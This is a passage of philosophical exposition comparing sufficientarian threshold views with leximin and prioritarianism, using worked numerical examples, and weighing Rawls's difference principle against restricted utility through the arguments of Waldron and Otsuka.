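The strict negative thesis follows from the same axioms. If the threshold is 0.5, then (0.5, 0.5) is better than (1, 0.2), because the second profile leaves someone below the threshold. Raising the second person to 1 in both profiles gives (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), and absolute individual improvement implies that (0.5, 1) is at least as good as (1, 1). Raising the first person from 0.5 to 1 therefore does not make the outcome better.

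Much depends, then, on whether absolute individual improvement is plausible. Alcantud and colleagues present it as an expression of the individualism in Frankfurt's view: giving someone the best possible life, without making anyone else worse off, shouldn't turn the better option into the worse one. But the axiom also applies when that person would do almost as well under the other option. With a threshold of 0.7, both the headcount rule and the utilitarian total rank (0.8, 0.2) above (0.2, 0.6). If the first person's levels rise to 1 and 0.9, the profiles become (1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.6). The first person now has only 0.1 at stake and the second has 0.4, so a utilitarian switches to the second profile, with a total of 1.5 against 1.2. The headcount rule ranks the two equally, which seems to ignore what the second person stands to lose. Alcantud and colleagues accept that anyone who finds one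 of their axioms unacceptable must reject the rule.

They also derive the rule using a liberal principle, noninterference, in place of monotonicity and absolute individual improvement. Suppose society prefers u to v, and then one person's welfare rises under both options or falls under both, while everyone else's stays the same. If that person is still better off under u, society must not switch to preferring v. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Applied to carelessness, it means that society shouldn't add to the losses of a careless person who hurt nobody else.

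An earlier theorem by Mariotti and Veneziani shows that no complete and transitive ranking combines noninterference with the weak Pareto principle, unless it follows one person's welfare. The headcount rule violates weak Pareto because it ranks an outcome no higher when everyone gains but nobody crosses the threshold. Breaking its ties in favour of such gains would mean giving up noninterference, so threshold theorists who want to respect the Pareto principle need to start from a different premise.

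### Pain relief and chocolates

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) arrived at a different threshold view by looking for a middle way between maximin and prioritarianism. To argue against maximin, he imagines one person in serious pain at welfare level 8.9 and 1,000 people in almost as much pain at 9.1. We can either give the first person a chocolate, which raises her to 9, or raise all the others to 100. Maximin and leximin both require us to give her the chocolate.

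His case against prioritarianism also involves chocolates. Suppose raising someone from level 1 to level 2 has a moral value of 100, raising them from 2 to 3 has a value of 99, and so on down to 1 for the step from 100 to 101. Ten people are at level 1 and 15,000 are at level 98. We can relieve the pain of the ten, which would raise each of them to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate, which would raise them to 99. Relieving one person's pain has a value of 100 + 99 + … + 51 = 3,775, so relieving all ten has a value of 37,750. A chocolate has a value of only 3, but 15,000 of them add up to 45,000. So according to prioritarianism, we should give out the chocolates rather than relieve the pain.

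Changing the weights only changes how many chocolates are needed to outweigh pain relief for the ten. On Crisp's figures, 12,584 are enough, and if each counted for a hundredth as much, about 1.26 million would be enough. The utilitarian total is higher with the chocolates once there are 501. As long as each well-off person's gain has the same positive value, enough of these gains will outweigh any amount of pain relief for the ten.

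Crisp's solution is to give nontrivial benefits below the line absolute priority over all benefits above it. Below the line, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients are, the more of them there are, and the larger it is. Above the line nobody has priority, and Crisp thinks it plausible to maximise the total. He bases this principle on an imaginary impartial spectator who takes up the position of each person affected. A benevolent spectator would count equal benefits equally, while a compassionate one would be especially concerned for people who are badly off, though this compassion ends once someone's life is good enough. Crisp's principle gets both cases right if the line is between 9.1 and 98.

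The chocolates case doesn't show that we need a threshold, because leximin and Voorhoeve's Complaint Model also imply that we should relieve the pain. The case counts only against rules that add up small gains without limit. Benbaji offers another explanation of why we favour the ten in *Sufficiency or Priority?*. Each of them would gain 50 units, while each well-off person would gain only one. Perhaps, at any level of welfare, the size of each person's benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it.

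Benbaji supports this with a case in which everyone is below the line. Some 100,000 young people have a disease that will kill them within days. We can cure one of them completely or give all of them one very pleasant day, and the pleasant days add up to more welfare. Benbaji thinks Crisp's principle recommends the pleasant days, which he finds implausible. Crisp had considered a similar choice, between releasing one person from a torture chamber and curing the migraines of several thousand people just below the line. He replied that his principle leaves the weights open, so the size of a benefit can be given enough weight to favor freeing the torture victim. But if extra weight for large benefits solves the problem below the line, it could also solve the chocolates case without a line.

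### Absolute priority and the size of the shortfall

Bossert and colleagues formalised Crisp's principle with a two-step rule in which wellbeing above the threshold matters only for breaking ties. If each person with wellbeing u below the threshold t contributes g(u) = −(t − u)², the best option under the first step is the one with the smallest sum of squared shortfalls.

| Option | Profile | Gaps from 10 | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps |
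|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 9, 40) | 7, 1, 0 | 8 | 50 |
| B | (6, 6, 13) | 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 32 |
| C | (6, 7, 11) | 4, 3, 0 | 7 | 25 |
| D | (5, 9, 12) | 5, 1, 0 | 6 | 26 |
| E | (0, 10, 10) | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 100 |

D ranks higher if we add up the gaps, but C ranks higher if we square them first. Moving from D to C reduces the worst-off person's gap from 5 to 4 and increases the middle person's gap from 1 to 3, a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. When we square the gaps, the gain is 25 − 16 = 9 and the loss is 9 − 1 = 8.

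Leximin also picks C, but it gives the middle person's loss no weight, whereas under the squared rule the worst-off person's gain narrowly outweighs that loss. If we added an option with the profile (5.9, 9, 11), the squared rule would prefer it to C, because its squared gaps sum to 17.81 rather than 25, but leximin would not. We could also raise the gaps to some other power. C overtakes D at a power of about 1.85, and as the power increases further, the rule approaches leximin among the people below the line.

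Unlike the headcount view, this rule satisfies the strong Pareto principle. If someone below the line gains and nobody loses, the new outcome ranks higher on the first comparison. If only people above the line gain and nobody loses, the two outcomes tie on the first comparison and the new one ranks higher on the second.

The general formula that Bossert and colleagues give can also include a fixed penalty for each person below the line. With squared gaps and a penalty of k, C scores 25 + 2k and E scores 100 + k, where lower is better. C scores better when k is below 75, and E scores better when k is above 75 because it leaves only one person below the line. As the penalty grows, the rule approaches Frankfurt's headcount. The headcount view and Crisp's view are therefore two extremes of one family of rules, which differ in how much weight they give to being below the line at all relative to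 the distance from it.

Bossert and colleagues also apply their rule to choices that affect how many people will exist. They prove that the critical level, the welfare at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse, can't be below the line. Suppose the line is at 10 and the critical level is 4. Then (4, 4) is as good as (4), so by strong Pareto (4, 7) is better than (4). Absolute priority lets us add people at or above the line to either side without changing the ranking, so (4, 7, 10) is better than (4, 10, 11). But strong Pareto ranks (4, 10, 11) higher.

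### Gaps between well-off people

Another argument for a threshold concerns people who are all doing very well. In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, ten Rich people are at level 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people are at level 90. We can give fine wine to one of the groups, raising each of its members by 2. Crisp finds it absurd to give the wine to the ten Rich people just because they are worse off. Even if the groups were the same size, he sees no reason to favour the Rich. Frankfurt similarly observed that we are quite unmoved by inequalities between the well-to-do and the rich.

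In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), the egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin disputed the example. Crisp replied in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003) that his figures stand for well-being and that the case is abstract, meant to isolate the relevant factors. A lonely or ill millionaire is therefore not a counterexample, because she may be far below level 80.

Benbaji agrees with Crisp about the wine but thinks it supports only a "weak" threshold view, a form of prioritarianism. On this view, benefits count for more the worse off their recipient is, but the extra weight shrinks steadily as people approach the line and reaches zero there. One formula is the total minus c times the sum of squared gaps below the line, where c sets the strength of the priority. In the five-option example, this selects A if c is below about 1.08, D if c is between about 1.08 and 2, and C if c is above 2. The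 weight doesn't change suddenly at the line, and no one has absolute priority, so the view handles the Beverly Hills case well. It doesn't solve the chocolates case, though, since enough chocolates can still outweigh the pain.

Benbaji describes a dilemma for stronger views, on which a benefit just below the line matters much more than one just above it. If the line is low, these views ignore differences between people who are only moderately well off and people who live in bliss, and if it is high, they give great priority to people who are already doing well. He responds by using at least three lines, which he calls the personhood, pain and luxury thresholds. Someone below a line has priority, though not absolute priority, over someone above it. Two people between the same pair of lines have equal claims, however far apart they are.

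Benbaji's main example concerns the lowest line. Suppose a person loses the mental capacities that make them a person if their welfare falls below −30. X is just above that level and will fall to −31 without help. Y is at −25, and the same resources would raise Y to −20. Y would gain more, but Benbaji expects most of us to find it more urgent to help X. If X's status as a person were secure, he thinks, this special urgency would disappear, even though X would still be worse off than Y. He infers that the line makes X's case urgent, since prioritarians would have to favour X to some degree in both cases. A prioritarian could reply that losing one's personhood is a much greater loss than one unit of welfare. The example depends on that loss being small in welfare but morally enormous.

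Timmer notes that Robert Huseby has also defended views with several thresholds. A simple formula for such views gives more weight to units of welfare in lower bands. Suppose the thresholds are at 6 and 10, and each unit has a weight of 20 below 6, 5 between 6 and 10, and 1 above 10. C then has the highest score, with 386 against 377 for D. If we move the lower threshold to 5 and keep the weights, D comes first, with 347 against 341 for C, so the result depends on where the thresholds are set.

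On Shields's shift view, we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and reasons of a different kind to benefit them further. For example, we have a special reason to teach children to read well enough to take part in their society. That reason no longer applies once they can, although teaching them literature may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Shields thinks many of our strongest reasons work like this, and he calls this shift in reasons the overlooked "grain of truth" in threshold views.

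Because the shift view doesn't settle which reasons apply above the line, it can be combined there with equality, prioritarianism or even maximin. Timmer points out that the negative thesis is one kind of shift. This makes Shields's view easier to defend than Frankfurt's or Crisp's, but it also decides fewer cases. Among the five options, the simple version with a fixed weight on every unit below the line never selects C, because it doesn't distinguish between the very badly off and people just short of enough.

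### How threshold views are related to leximin

When welfare takes only two values, such as having enough and not having enough, the headcount rule and leximin are the same rule. As Chambers and Ye acknowledge, this shows little by itself, because every ranking that treats people alike and counts a move from the lower value to the higher as an improvement is the same in this case. Ranking by the utilitarian total also gives the same result.

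Chambers and Ye find a closer connection through an axiom they call sufficientarian judgment. If everyone starts at the same level and a change in Alice's position makes society worse, then under this axiom no change in Bob's position can make up for any of the damage. Together with separability and anonymity, the axiom leads to the headcount rule. A weaker version, which leximin satisfies, allows a gain for Bob to make up for part of the damage but never all of it. In a society of two people, every complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the weaker version along with separability and anonymity is a form of leximin, and the headcount rule is the special case with only two levels. With three people, Chambers and Ye found another rule that meets these conditions.

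Suppose Alice and Bob are both at 10, which is also the threshold, and Alice falls to 5. If Bob then rises to 100, the outcome is no better under the headcount rule. Leximin ranks (5, 100) above (5, 10) but still below (10, 10). By the utilitarian total, (5, 100) is far better than (10, 10). So under both the headcount rule and leximin, Bob's gain can't cancel out Alice's loss. But the headcount rule, unlike leximin, would count no loss if Alice fell from 12 to 11, or from 5 to 3.

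Adding more lines closes this gap. We could first minimise the number of people below the lowest line, then break ties by the number below the next line, and so on. With lines at 6, 7 and 10, options B and C have nobody below 6, while A, D and E each have one person there. C has one person below 7 and B has two, so C wins, as it does under leximin. This procedure is the headcount rule when there is only one line, and it becomes leximin when there is a line at every level of welfare. A defender of leximin can therefore ask Frankfurt why only one of these lines should matter. Frankfurt can reply by asking why a line at 91 should matter to people who already have everything they need.

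## The case for a guaranteed minimum with the total maximised above it

A minimum can also protect people without giving anyone's benefits extra weight. Under the floor constraint, the best option is the one with the highest total among those in which everyone reaches the minimum. With a fixed population, this is also the option with the highest average. The position suits people who think nobody should be destitute but see no reason to limit other people's gains once nobody is.

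### How a floor differs from a threshold

The constraint differs most clearly from the threshold views when no option meets the floor. With a floor of 10, all five options in the original example fail, and the threshold views rank them but the constraint doesn't. A government too poor to bring everyone up to its floor therefore needs a second rule for deciding whom to help.

When some option brings everyone up to the floor, the constraint agrees with Crisp's view, provided that his line is at the same level. On Crisp's view, such an option beats every option that leaves someone below the line, because it leaves no shortfall to reduce, and the total decides among the options that meet the floor. Under Frankfurt's strict negative thesis, by contrast, these options are all equally good.

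The disagreement with the difference principle is larger. In the earlier example of three equal-sized groups, the difference principle selected arrangement Q, with prospects of 8, 10 and 16, over R, with 7, 11 and 24. Any floor up to 7 reverses that choice. Under R the bottom group loses 1 and the other two gain a combined 9, and the bottom group's loss gets no extra weight as long as the group stays at or above the floor. If we raise the floor to 8, the highest achievable minimum, Q is selected again. A floor set that high protects the worst off as much as maximin does, so the dispute is about lower floors.

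### Restricted utility

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) examines in detail a version of this position that he calls restricted utility. It keeps his principles of equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, but replaces the difference principle with a requirement to maximise average utility while guaranteeing a suitable social minimum. Rawls considered it the strongest rival to his principles among views that give utility a prominent role.

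The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* mentions three ways to set the minimum: a balance of citizens' intuitions about what is decent, a third of the median market income, or the lowest level that meets the basic needs of a decent human life.

Rawls himself accepted a guaranteed minimum. According to *Social minimum* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge lexicon of his thought, he endorsed a principle of basic needs that comes before even the equal liberties. He also thought that a constitution should guarantee the minimum people need to exercise their liberties, while legislatures apply the difference principle. Both sides therefore agree that everyone's basic needs come first, but disagree about what society should aim for after that.

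### The strains of commitment

One of Rawls's arguments for protecting the worst off depends on the parties in the original position making an agreement. People who make an agreement in good faith must expect to be able to keep it, however things turn out. This agreement covers a whole life, so those who do badly have no second chance, whereas a gambler who loses can try to win the money back. Nor can they plead ignorance, because the parties knew the possible outcomes. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. If one principle might put people in positions they could not accept, and another never would, the parties must agree to the second.

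The strains of commitment provide a strong argument against maximising average utility without restrictions. That principle might allow a majority to limit the religious freedom of a small minority, for example, and the minority could hardly be expected to affirm it. The argument doesn't require an estimate of how likely this is. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, treats the argument as independent of the claim that maximin is the rational choice in the original position, a claim he calls "precarious".

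Jeremy Waldron argued in a 1986 essay, *John Rawls and the Social Minimum*, that the same reasoning leads to a floor based on need. If life at 7 is decent, people in the bottom group under R can keep their agreement, and the strains of commitment give them no reason to insist on the 8 they would have under Q. To reach the difference principle, Rawls would have to assume, unrealistically in Waldron's view, that the worst off withdraw their allegiance over any avoidable sacrifice, however well off they are. *Rawls and a social minimum*, a set of Pomona College course notes, describes his complaint as being that Rawls never explained why people need the higher minimum to avoid the strains.

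Waldron's reply succeeds against this form of the argument, but it gives no reason to maximise the average above the floor. The strains of commitment don't rule out either arrangement if people could live with each of them.

Waldron (2011) later considered, in *Socioeconomic Rights and Theories of Justice*, where a guarantee against poverty would fit in Rawls's theory. Adding a list of welfare rights to the basic liberties would leave few questions to be settled by the difference principle, because those rights would already determine much of how society uses its resources. But reasoning from the original position might still require the principle that governs inequalities to include limits on poverty.

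### Why Rawls gave up the maximin argument here

Rawls's case against unrestricted utility uses maximin as a rule of thumb for choice under uncertainty. He gives three conditions for using it, the third being that every other option has a worst outcome far below what the parties could guarantee by following maximin. This condition is met most fully when those outcomes would be intolerable. The parties then have good reason to look only at the worst outcomes, because a larger gain elsewhere could not make up for them.

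A guaranteed minimum removes the reason for considering only the worst outcome. Restricted utility protects the same liberties and opportunities as Rawls's own principles, and its minimum rules out serious poverty. The worst that can happen to someone is therefore a decent life with less income than the difference principle would have provided, which may still be a reason to prefer the difference principle.

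Rawls accepts this. In what he calls the second fundamental comparison, he compares his own principles with restricted utility. He argues from publicity, reciprocity and stability instead, and also leaves out arguments from probability. He admits that this comparison is less conclusive than the one with unrestricted utility and "turns on a more delicate balance of less decisive considerations".

### Publicity, reciprocity and stability

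Publicity means that citizens know which principles govern their institutions and why. Rawls thinks this knowledge educates them, since people who grow up in a just society learn from its public culture to see themselves as free and equal citizens engaged in fair cooperation. Restricted utility includes the same picture of citizens and society, so publicity alone favours neither principle. Rawls uses it to lead into the question of whether each principle fits the idea of cooperation for mutual advantage.

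His answer is the argument from reciprocity, which Otsuka (2025) illustrates with a set of incomes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. Suppose that society has two groups of equal size, and that equal division would give everyone $30,000. The incomes in the other two rows are Otsuka's.

| Arrangement | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
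| Equal division | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Difference principle | $50,000 | $75,000 | $62,500 |
| Restricted utility | $40,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |

Rawls again takes equal division as the benchmark. The parties agree to inequalities that raise everyone's income, until the less advantaged reach $50,000. Past that point, one group can gain only if the other loses. Rawls calls this range the conflict segment, and describes the difference principle as an agreement not to enter it. The better off owe part of their advantage to a loss for the worse off when the two groups have $100,000 and $40,000, but not when they have $75,000 and $50,000.

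The argument from stability concerns whether people would go on supporting the arrangement. The more advantaged have a motive to renegotiate the difference principle, because they could each gain another $25,000. Rawls thinks they would hold back because they would have learned to value reciprocity, would recognise that their talents and their society have already benefited them, and would value the trust that comes from not exploiting every shift in bargaining power. Restricted utility, by contrast, requires the less advantaged to give up $10,000 a year so that people who are already better off can have more. Rawls calls this "an extreme demand". He thinks we are more disposed to return benefits than to accept losses out of sympathy with those who gain.

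These are claims about psychology, and Rawls offers little evidence for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the low political participation of the poorest citizens in modern welfare states. But those states may also fail to secure the equal political influence and fair opportunity that restricted utility guarantees, so their record is weak evidence about restricted utility. Rawls also allows that even the difference principle may permit inequalities too great for stability. The argument gives the difference principle some support, but probably not enough to choose it over restricted utility.

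### Measuring the average and setting the minimum

Rawls also objects that it is hard to tell which arrangement maximises average utility, and that the uncertainty would cause mistrust. In the table, which arrangement restricted utility selects depends on how utility is measured. If utility is proportional to income, as Rawls assumes when he draws his diagram, restricted utility selects the arrangement with the $40,000 minimum. It still does if utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling anyone's income adds the same amount. But if utility is minus one divided by income, average utility is higher with incomes of $50,000 and $75,000, and restricted utility selects the same arrangement as the difference principle. The difference principle has a clear practical advantage here, because applying it requires knowing only that $50,000 is more than $40,000. A government would still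 have to predict which policies lead to which incomes, but it would not have to settle how quickly extra money loses its value.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested that people who adjust the minimum until it seems right may be following the difference principle without realising it, in which case restricted utility would not be a real alternative to that principle. Waldron answered this objection with a standard of basic needs, which sets the minimum independently of how well off the worst-off group could be. Rawls accepted in a footnote to the *Restatement* that his earlier claim was "mistaken".

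Rawls continued to think that the needs-based minimum was vague, since what counts as a decent life depends partly on how wealthy the society is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* (2004) gives the example of health care, where there is probably no limit to what a society could spend on improving people's capability for health, so it has to decide when it has done enough. If citizens disagree, the better off may keep pressing for a lower minimum. Such vagueness is only a modest objection to restricted utility, because a legislature can settle on a figure and revise it. Rawls also concedes that the minimums under the two principles might be close in practice.

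### Whether a decent minimum is enough for equal citizens

Rawls's most direct reply to Waldron is that people can find the strains of commitment excessive in two ways. They may become resentful and ready to use violence against a society they think oppresses them. Or they may become cynical and withdraw from public life because they no longer see the society's principles as their own. Rawls grants that a minimum covering basic needs would prevent the resentment and violence, but he doubts that it would prevent the withdrawal. In his view, people will see themselves as full members of society only if they can see how the greater advantages of others work to their own good.

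A defender of restricted utility could answer by raising the floor. If people withdraw at $40,000 but not at $45,000, the minimum should be $45,000, and society can still maximise the average above it. This works if withdrawal depends on how much people have, but not if they withdraw because they know society made them poorer to make richer people richer still. That would be true at any floor below the highest possible one. Rawls needs this second explanation, so his reply to Waldron depends on the argument from reciprocity.

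There are other reasons to worry about the gap between rich and poor. Pomona College's *What About a Social Minimum?* observes that Waldron's floor lets the gap keep growing, and that the rich may bid up the price of food and housing, so the poor need more money to meet the same needs. A floor defined by needs would then have to rise. Rawls adds that large inequalities can let a wealthy minority dominate politics and can make people of lower status feel inferior. The danger of political domination is a weaker objection to restricted utility than to a floor alone, because restricted utility also requires citizens to have a fair chance of political influence. The danger to people's sense of equal standing remains and gives Rawls a reason to want a smaller gap, but it doesn't show that society must maximise the income of the bottom group.

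### Otsuka's objection to the argument from reciprocity

Otsuka argues that Rawls derives the difference principle from reciprocity only by considering the possible arrangements in a particular order. An arrangement of $50,000 and $75,000 leaves everyone better off than equal division, but so does one of $40,000 and $100,000. Rawls reaches the first of these sooner because he moves away from equality in small steps and treats each new arrangement as the benchmark for the next.

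Equal division requires very high taxes on large incomes, and each step away from it lowers them. Otsuka sees no reason to consider higher taxes before lower ones. We could compare equal division directly with $40,000 for the less advantaged and $100,000 for the more advantaged, find that everyone gains, and make the unequal division the new benchmark. Moving to $50,000 and $75,000 would then cost each of the more advantaged $25,000, and this would be the move that violates reciprocity.

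One might reply that the arrangement under the difference principle is the only efficient one that is better for both groups than every inefficient arrangement on the curve. Otsuka answers that nobody has reason to stay at an inefficient arrangement, so being better than all of them is no advantage over another efficient arrangement. He also recalls that the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why, if the worse endowed may say that they will cooperate only on terms that give them as much as possible, the better endowed may not say the same.

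This objection defeats the step-by-step argument. Rawls can still say that the difference principle selects the most equal of the efficient arrangements, which makes it a natural compromise between equality and efficiency. But someone who doesn't already value equality of income for its own sake could prefer a different compromise.

Otsuka then repairs the argument by using the original position as the equal starting point. Suppose each party has the same chance of belonging to either group. Their expected income is $70,000 under restricted utility and $62,500 under the difference principle, and the social minimum protects them from a dire outcome. All of them would choose restricted utility, so it is the mutually advantageous agreement when judged from the original position. This is the best argument for maximising the average above a floor, but it depends on equal chances, which Rawls refuses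 to assume.

### Justifying an arrangement to each person

Although Otsuka thinks the repaired argument from reciprocity supports restricted utility, he defends the difference principle on other grounds. He asks how the more advantaged could justify restricted utility to the less advantaged. Under the difference principle, the more advantaged would already have $75,000 and the less advantaged $50,000. Restricted utility would give the more advantaged another $25,000 at the expense of people who would have less than $75,000 under either arrangement.

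Choice behind a veil of ignorance leaves this complaint out because it treats different people as if they were one person facing a risk. Otsuka shows this by adding numbers to Nagel's case of the family that can move to the city or the suburb. In the city, the healthy child would have a welfare of 20 and the disabled child 10. In the suburb, they would have 25 and 6. If there were only one child, with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled, the suburb would be better, because expected welfare would be 15.5 there against 15 in the city, and the child who risks the loss is also the one who may get the gain. With two children, one gains and the other loses, and Otsuka thinks the family should move to the city.

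The argument becomes harder when the people who are worst off under one arrangement would be better off than others under another. Suppose a society can build its economy on either information technology or industry. People with mathematical skills, whom Otsuka calls quants, do better in the information technology economy, and people who are good with their hands, the mechanics, do better in the industrial one.

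| Economy and principle | Mechanics | Quants |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, difference principle | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Technology, restricted utility | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Industry, difference principle | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Industry, restricted utility | $100,000 | $40,000 |

The mechanics are the least advantaged group in the technology economy under the difference principle, and they would have twice as much in an industrial economy governed by restricted utility. Rawls therefore can't tell them that every alternative would leave them worse off. He compares whoever is worst off under one arrangement with whoever is worst off under another. Otsuka objects that we owe a justification to particular people, who care about how they themselves fare.

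Otsuka therefore compares the mechanics' complaint under the first arrangement in the table with the quants' complaint under the last. The mechanics lose more by not getting the other arrangement, $50,000 against $35,000. But the quants end up with a lower income, $40,000 against $50,000, and are further behind the other group, by $60,000 against $25,000. Otsuka judges that the quants have the stronger complaint overall, which favours the difference principle. The case for that principle is stronger still if the mechanics are the least advantaged under both principles, as they are when the economy is fixed, because all their grounds for complaint then count against restricted utility.

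This is a better defence than the argument from reciprocity, but it doesn't make the difference principle fundamental. If restricted utility gave the less advantaged $49,000 and the more advantaged $150,000, choosing the difference principle instead would leave the less advantaged $1,000 better off and the more advantaged $75,000 worse off. The more advantaged could well have the stronger complaint. Otsuka accepts that the result depends on how steeply the bottom group's income falls. Like Rawls, he assumes it would fall more steeply than this in a society with equal liberties, fair opportunities and the power to tax and transfer income.

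The defence also weakens over time. The choice of principle would affect when couples conceive their children, and so who is born. Otsuka estimates that after about 80 years, nearly everyone in the workforce would owe their existence to that choice. People living on $40,000 under restricted utility could not then say that they would have had more under the difference principle, since they would never have been born. So the complaint that best supports the difference principle is open mainly to people already alive when society chooses, although Rawls meant his principles to govern institutions for generations.

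## Whether the line can be placed without being arbitrary

Threshold views and floor constraints both need a number for where the line or floor sits. The most common objection to threshold views is that nobody can justify the number. In a remark that Crisp quotes, the philosopher Richard Arneson said he could not see how to pick out any level "such that if a person has that level, she has 'enough'".

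Some critics who call the line arbitrary doubt that any level of welfare has the importance that threshold views attach to it. Others accept that having enough matters but think the exact level is indeterminate, so that welfare levels of 9, 10 and 11 are equally defensible as the threshold.

A threshold may also give too much weight to small differences. If the line is at 10, a person at 9.99 and a person at 10.01 have almost indistinguishable lives. Yet on the absolute-priority view, raising the first by 0.005 outweighs raising the second to 1,000. On the headcount view, lifting the first to 10 counts for as much as lifting someone there from 0, and any benefit to the second counts for nothing. Crisp avoids the 9.99 case by limiting priority to nontrivial benefits, but he accepts a version with larger numbers. If the line is at 25, his principle implies that we should raise one person from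 22 to 24 rather than raise a whole group from 26 to 100. He thinks this is less implausible than it looks, because compassion gives us a special reason to help the person below the line and no such reason to help those above it.

### Moving the line

The exact number matters more under some rules than others. The table shows which of the five original options comes first as the line moves, with the winning score in brackets.

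| Line | Most people at or above it | Smallest total shortfall | Smallest sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D (3) | A, B, C, D (0) | A, B, C, D (0) |
| 9 | A, D, E (2) | D (4) | C (13) |
| 10 | E (2) | D (6) | C (25) |
| 11 | A, B, C, D (1) | D (8) | D (40) |
| 21 | A (1) | A (30) | A (468) |

The headcount view is very sensitive to where the line is set. E, (0, 10, 10), wins outright with the line at 10, ties with A and D at 9, and comes last at 11. The two shortfall rules are less sensitive. Lowering the line from 10 to 9 doesn't change the choice under either rule, and the rule based on squared gaps switches from C to D only when the line rises past 10.5. If people disagree by only a point or so about what counts as enough, that is a serious problem for the headcount view and a smaller one for the shortfall rules.

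The first and last rows show a dilemma for all three rules. With the line at 3, options A to D leave nobody short, so an absolute-priority view that maximises the total above the line selects A, (3, 9, 40). The line is too low for the person at 3 to count as deprived. With the line at 21, nearly everyone is below it under every option, so it protects nobody in particular. Even the best-off person's rise from 11 to 21 counts as relief of deprivation, and both shortfall rules also select A.

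In *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, Davies (2023) considers a low line set at bare subsistence. Everyone needs food and oxygen, but this line puts all people who aren't at risk of dying into one group and treats everything else they have as luxury. In *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, Hiebert (2015) uses an example with the line at 100. If we can raise either a tycoon from 5,000 to 5,500 or someone else from 101 to 600, Crisp's principle favours the tycoon, whose gain is larger by one unit.

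### Whether any value supports a line

A more radical objection is that no value supports a threshold, wherever it is placed. In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall makes this objection to threshold views about which outcomes are better. He leaves aside threshold views about what people owe one another as a matter of justice.

Segall argues by elimination. He first asks whether helping people below the line is especially good for somebody. It need not be better for the recipients, because threshold views favour giving a spoonful of caviar to a hungry homeless person over a wealthy connoisseur even if both would get the same utility from it. The value can't lie in the giver's virtue, because an outcome is also better when a poor man escapes poverty by striking gold. It can't lie in benefits to third parties or to society as a whole either, because with the line at 20, threshold views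 rank (21, 22) above (19, 25), although the better-off person has less and the total is smaller.

Threshold views can even favour an option that is worse for the only person affected. Segall imagines a patient, Bob, who can have a treatment that guarantees him a utility of 21 or one that gives him an equal chance of 19 or 30. The second has the higher expected utility, 24.5, but absolute priority below the line requires the first. Threshold views therefore need an impersonal value, one that can make an outcome better even if it is better for nobody. Egalitarians can appeal to equality, but Segall considers virtue, desert, autonomy, fairness and priority for the worse off, and finds that none explains why a line should matter.

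Segall's argument is weaker than it looks. He allows prioritarians simply to hold that a unit of utility has more impersonal value the worse off its recipient is. A threshold theorist could likewise hold that it is good in itself for people to have enough, which is how Timmer understands a threshold with intrinsic value. Unlike a prioritarian, though, a threshold theorist has to explain why something special happens at 20 rather than 19. Segall presents his argument as independent of where the line goes, but it is strongest if no location makes sense.

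### Levels that people have reason to care about

The line can be placed without being arbitrary when it concerns a single good with a natural stopping point. Timmer's simplest example is food. Once a person has enough to be well nourished, more food does not improve their nourishment, so if nourishment is what justice requires, the line belongs at that point. A stopping point is harder to find for welfare as a whole, and defenders of thresholds disagree about which standard to use. Zameska lists contentment, autonomy and the "conditions of freedom" among the standards they have proposed.

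Crisp answers Arneson by appealing to an impartial spectator, whose compassion is supposed to supply a "nonarbitrary basis" for the line. He considers tying compassion to needs but thinks it extends beyond them. In a society of very wealthy people and a poor group whose needs are all met, compassion would still favour some transfers to the poor. He also sees a difficulty with any fixed level of welfare. Suppose the line is at 5, a contented dog is at 3, and 1,000 human beings in considerable pain are at 6. His principle would favour giving the dog better biscuits, which raise it to 4, over pain relief that raises all the humans to 20. Few people would feel more compassion for the dog, so compassion doesn't seem to follow a single level of welfare.

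Compassion also seems to fade gradually. Crisp grants that a compassionate person would ordinarily feel for someone with a severe headache whose life is otherwise going very well, but he classes this concern as "mere" benevolence. That classification assumes a line and doesn't help us find one. Segall points to a later reply in which Crisp described the spectator's feeling as a "modified form of compassion that tracks just claims". If compassion tracks just claims, we need to know where those claims end before we can use compassion to place the line.

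Contentment gives a more definite answer. In an early version of Robert Huseby's view, as Basili and colleagues describe it, the main line is where a person is content with their life, and a lower line is where their basic needs are met. Davies also defends contentment and adds tolerability. A small change in circumstances can turn a life that someone finds intolerable into one they can tolerate, which explains how a small step could have great moral importance. Most other proposals leave this unexplained. But contentment depends on what people expect. Someone used to deprivation may count as having enough, while someone with expensive tastes may not. Davies discusses both of these familiar objections to subjective standards. A government would also have trouble applying the standard, because it can't observe contentment as it can observe whether people have food or schooling.

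David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen propose a more objective standard, freedom from duress. As Davies explains it, people have enough when they face no significant pressure or obstacles in "central areas of human life". Other writers base the standard on the capacities that people need for autonomy. Davies agrees that these standards can make small differences important, since an obstacle that someone can barely manage is very different from a slightly larger one that overwhelms them.

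He objects that the standards don't fit everybody. Some people with significant cognitive disabilities cannot form long-term plans, but they can be happy and have loving relationships. A line based on autonomy implies that their lives can never be good enough. Its defenders could reply that getting closer to the line is still worthwhile, but the line was supposed to matter because crossing it makes a large difference, and these people will never cross it. A line based on freedom from duress has the opposite problem, because a highly dependent person might face no pressure or obstacles and still live badly for lack of support.

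These proposals show that some levels matter, at least for particular goods or particular people. But they don't identify one level of overall welfare that is enough for everyone, which the headcount and shortfall rules require.

### Making less depend on the exact point

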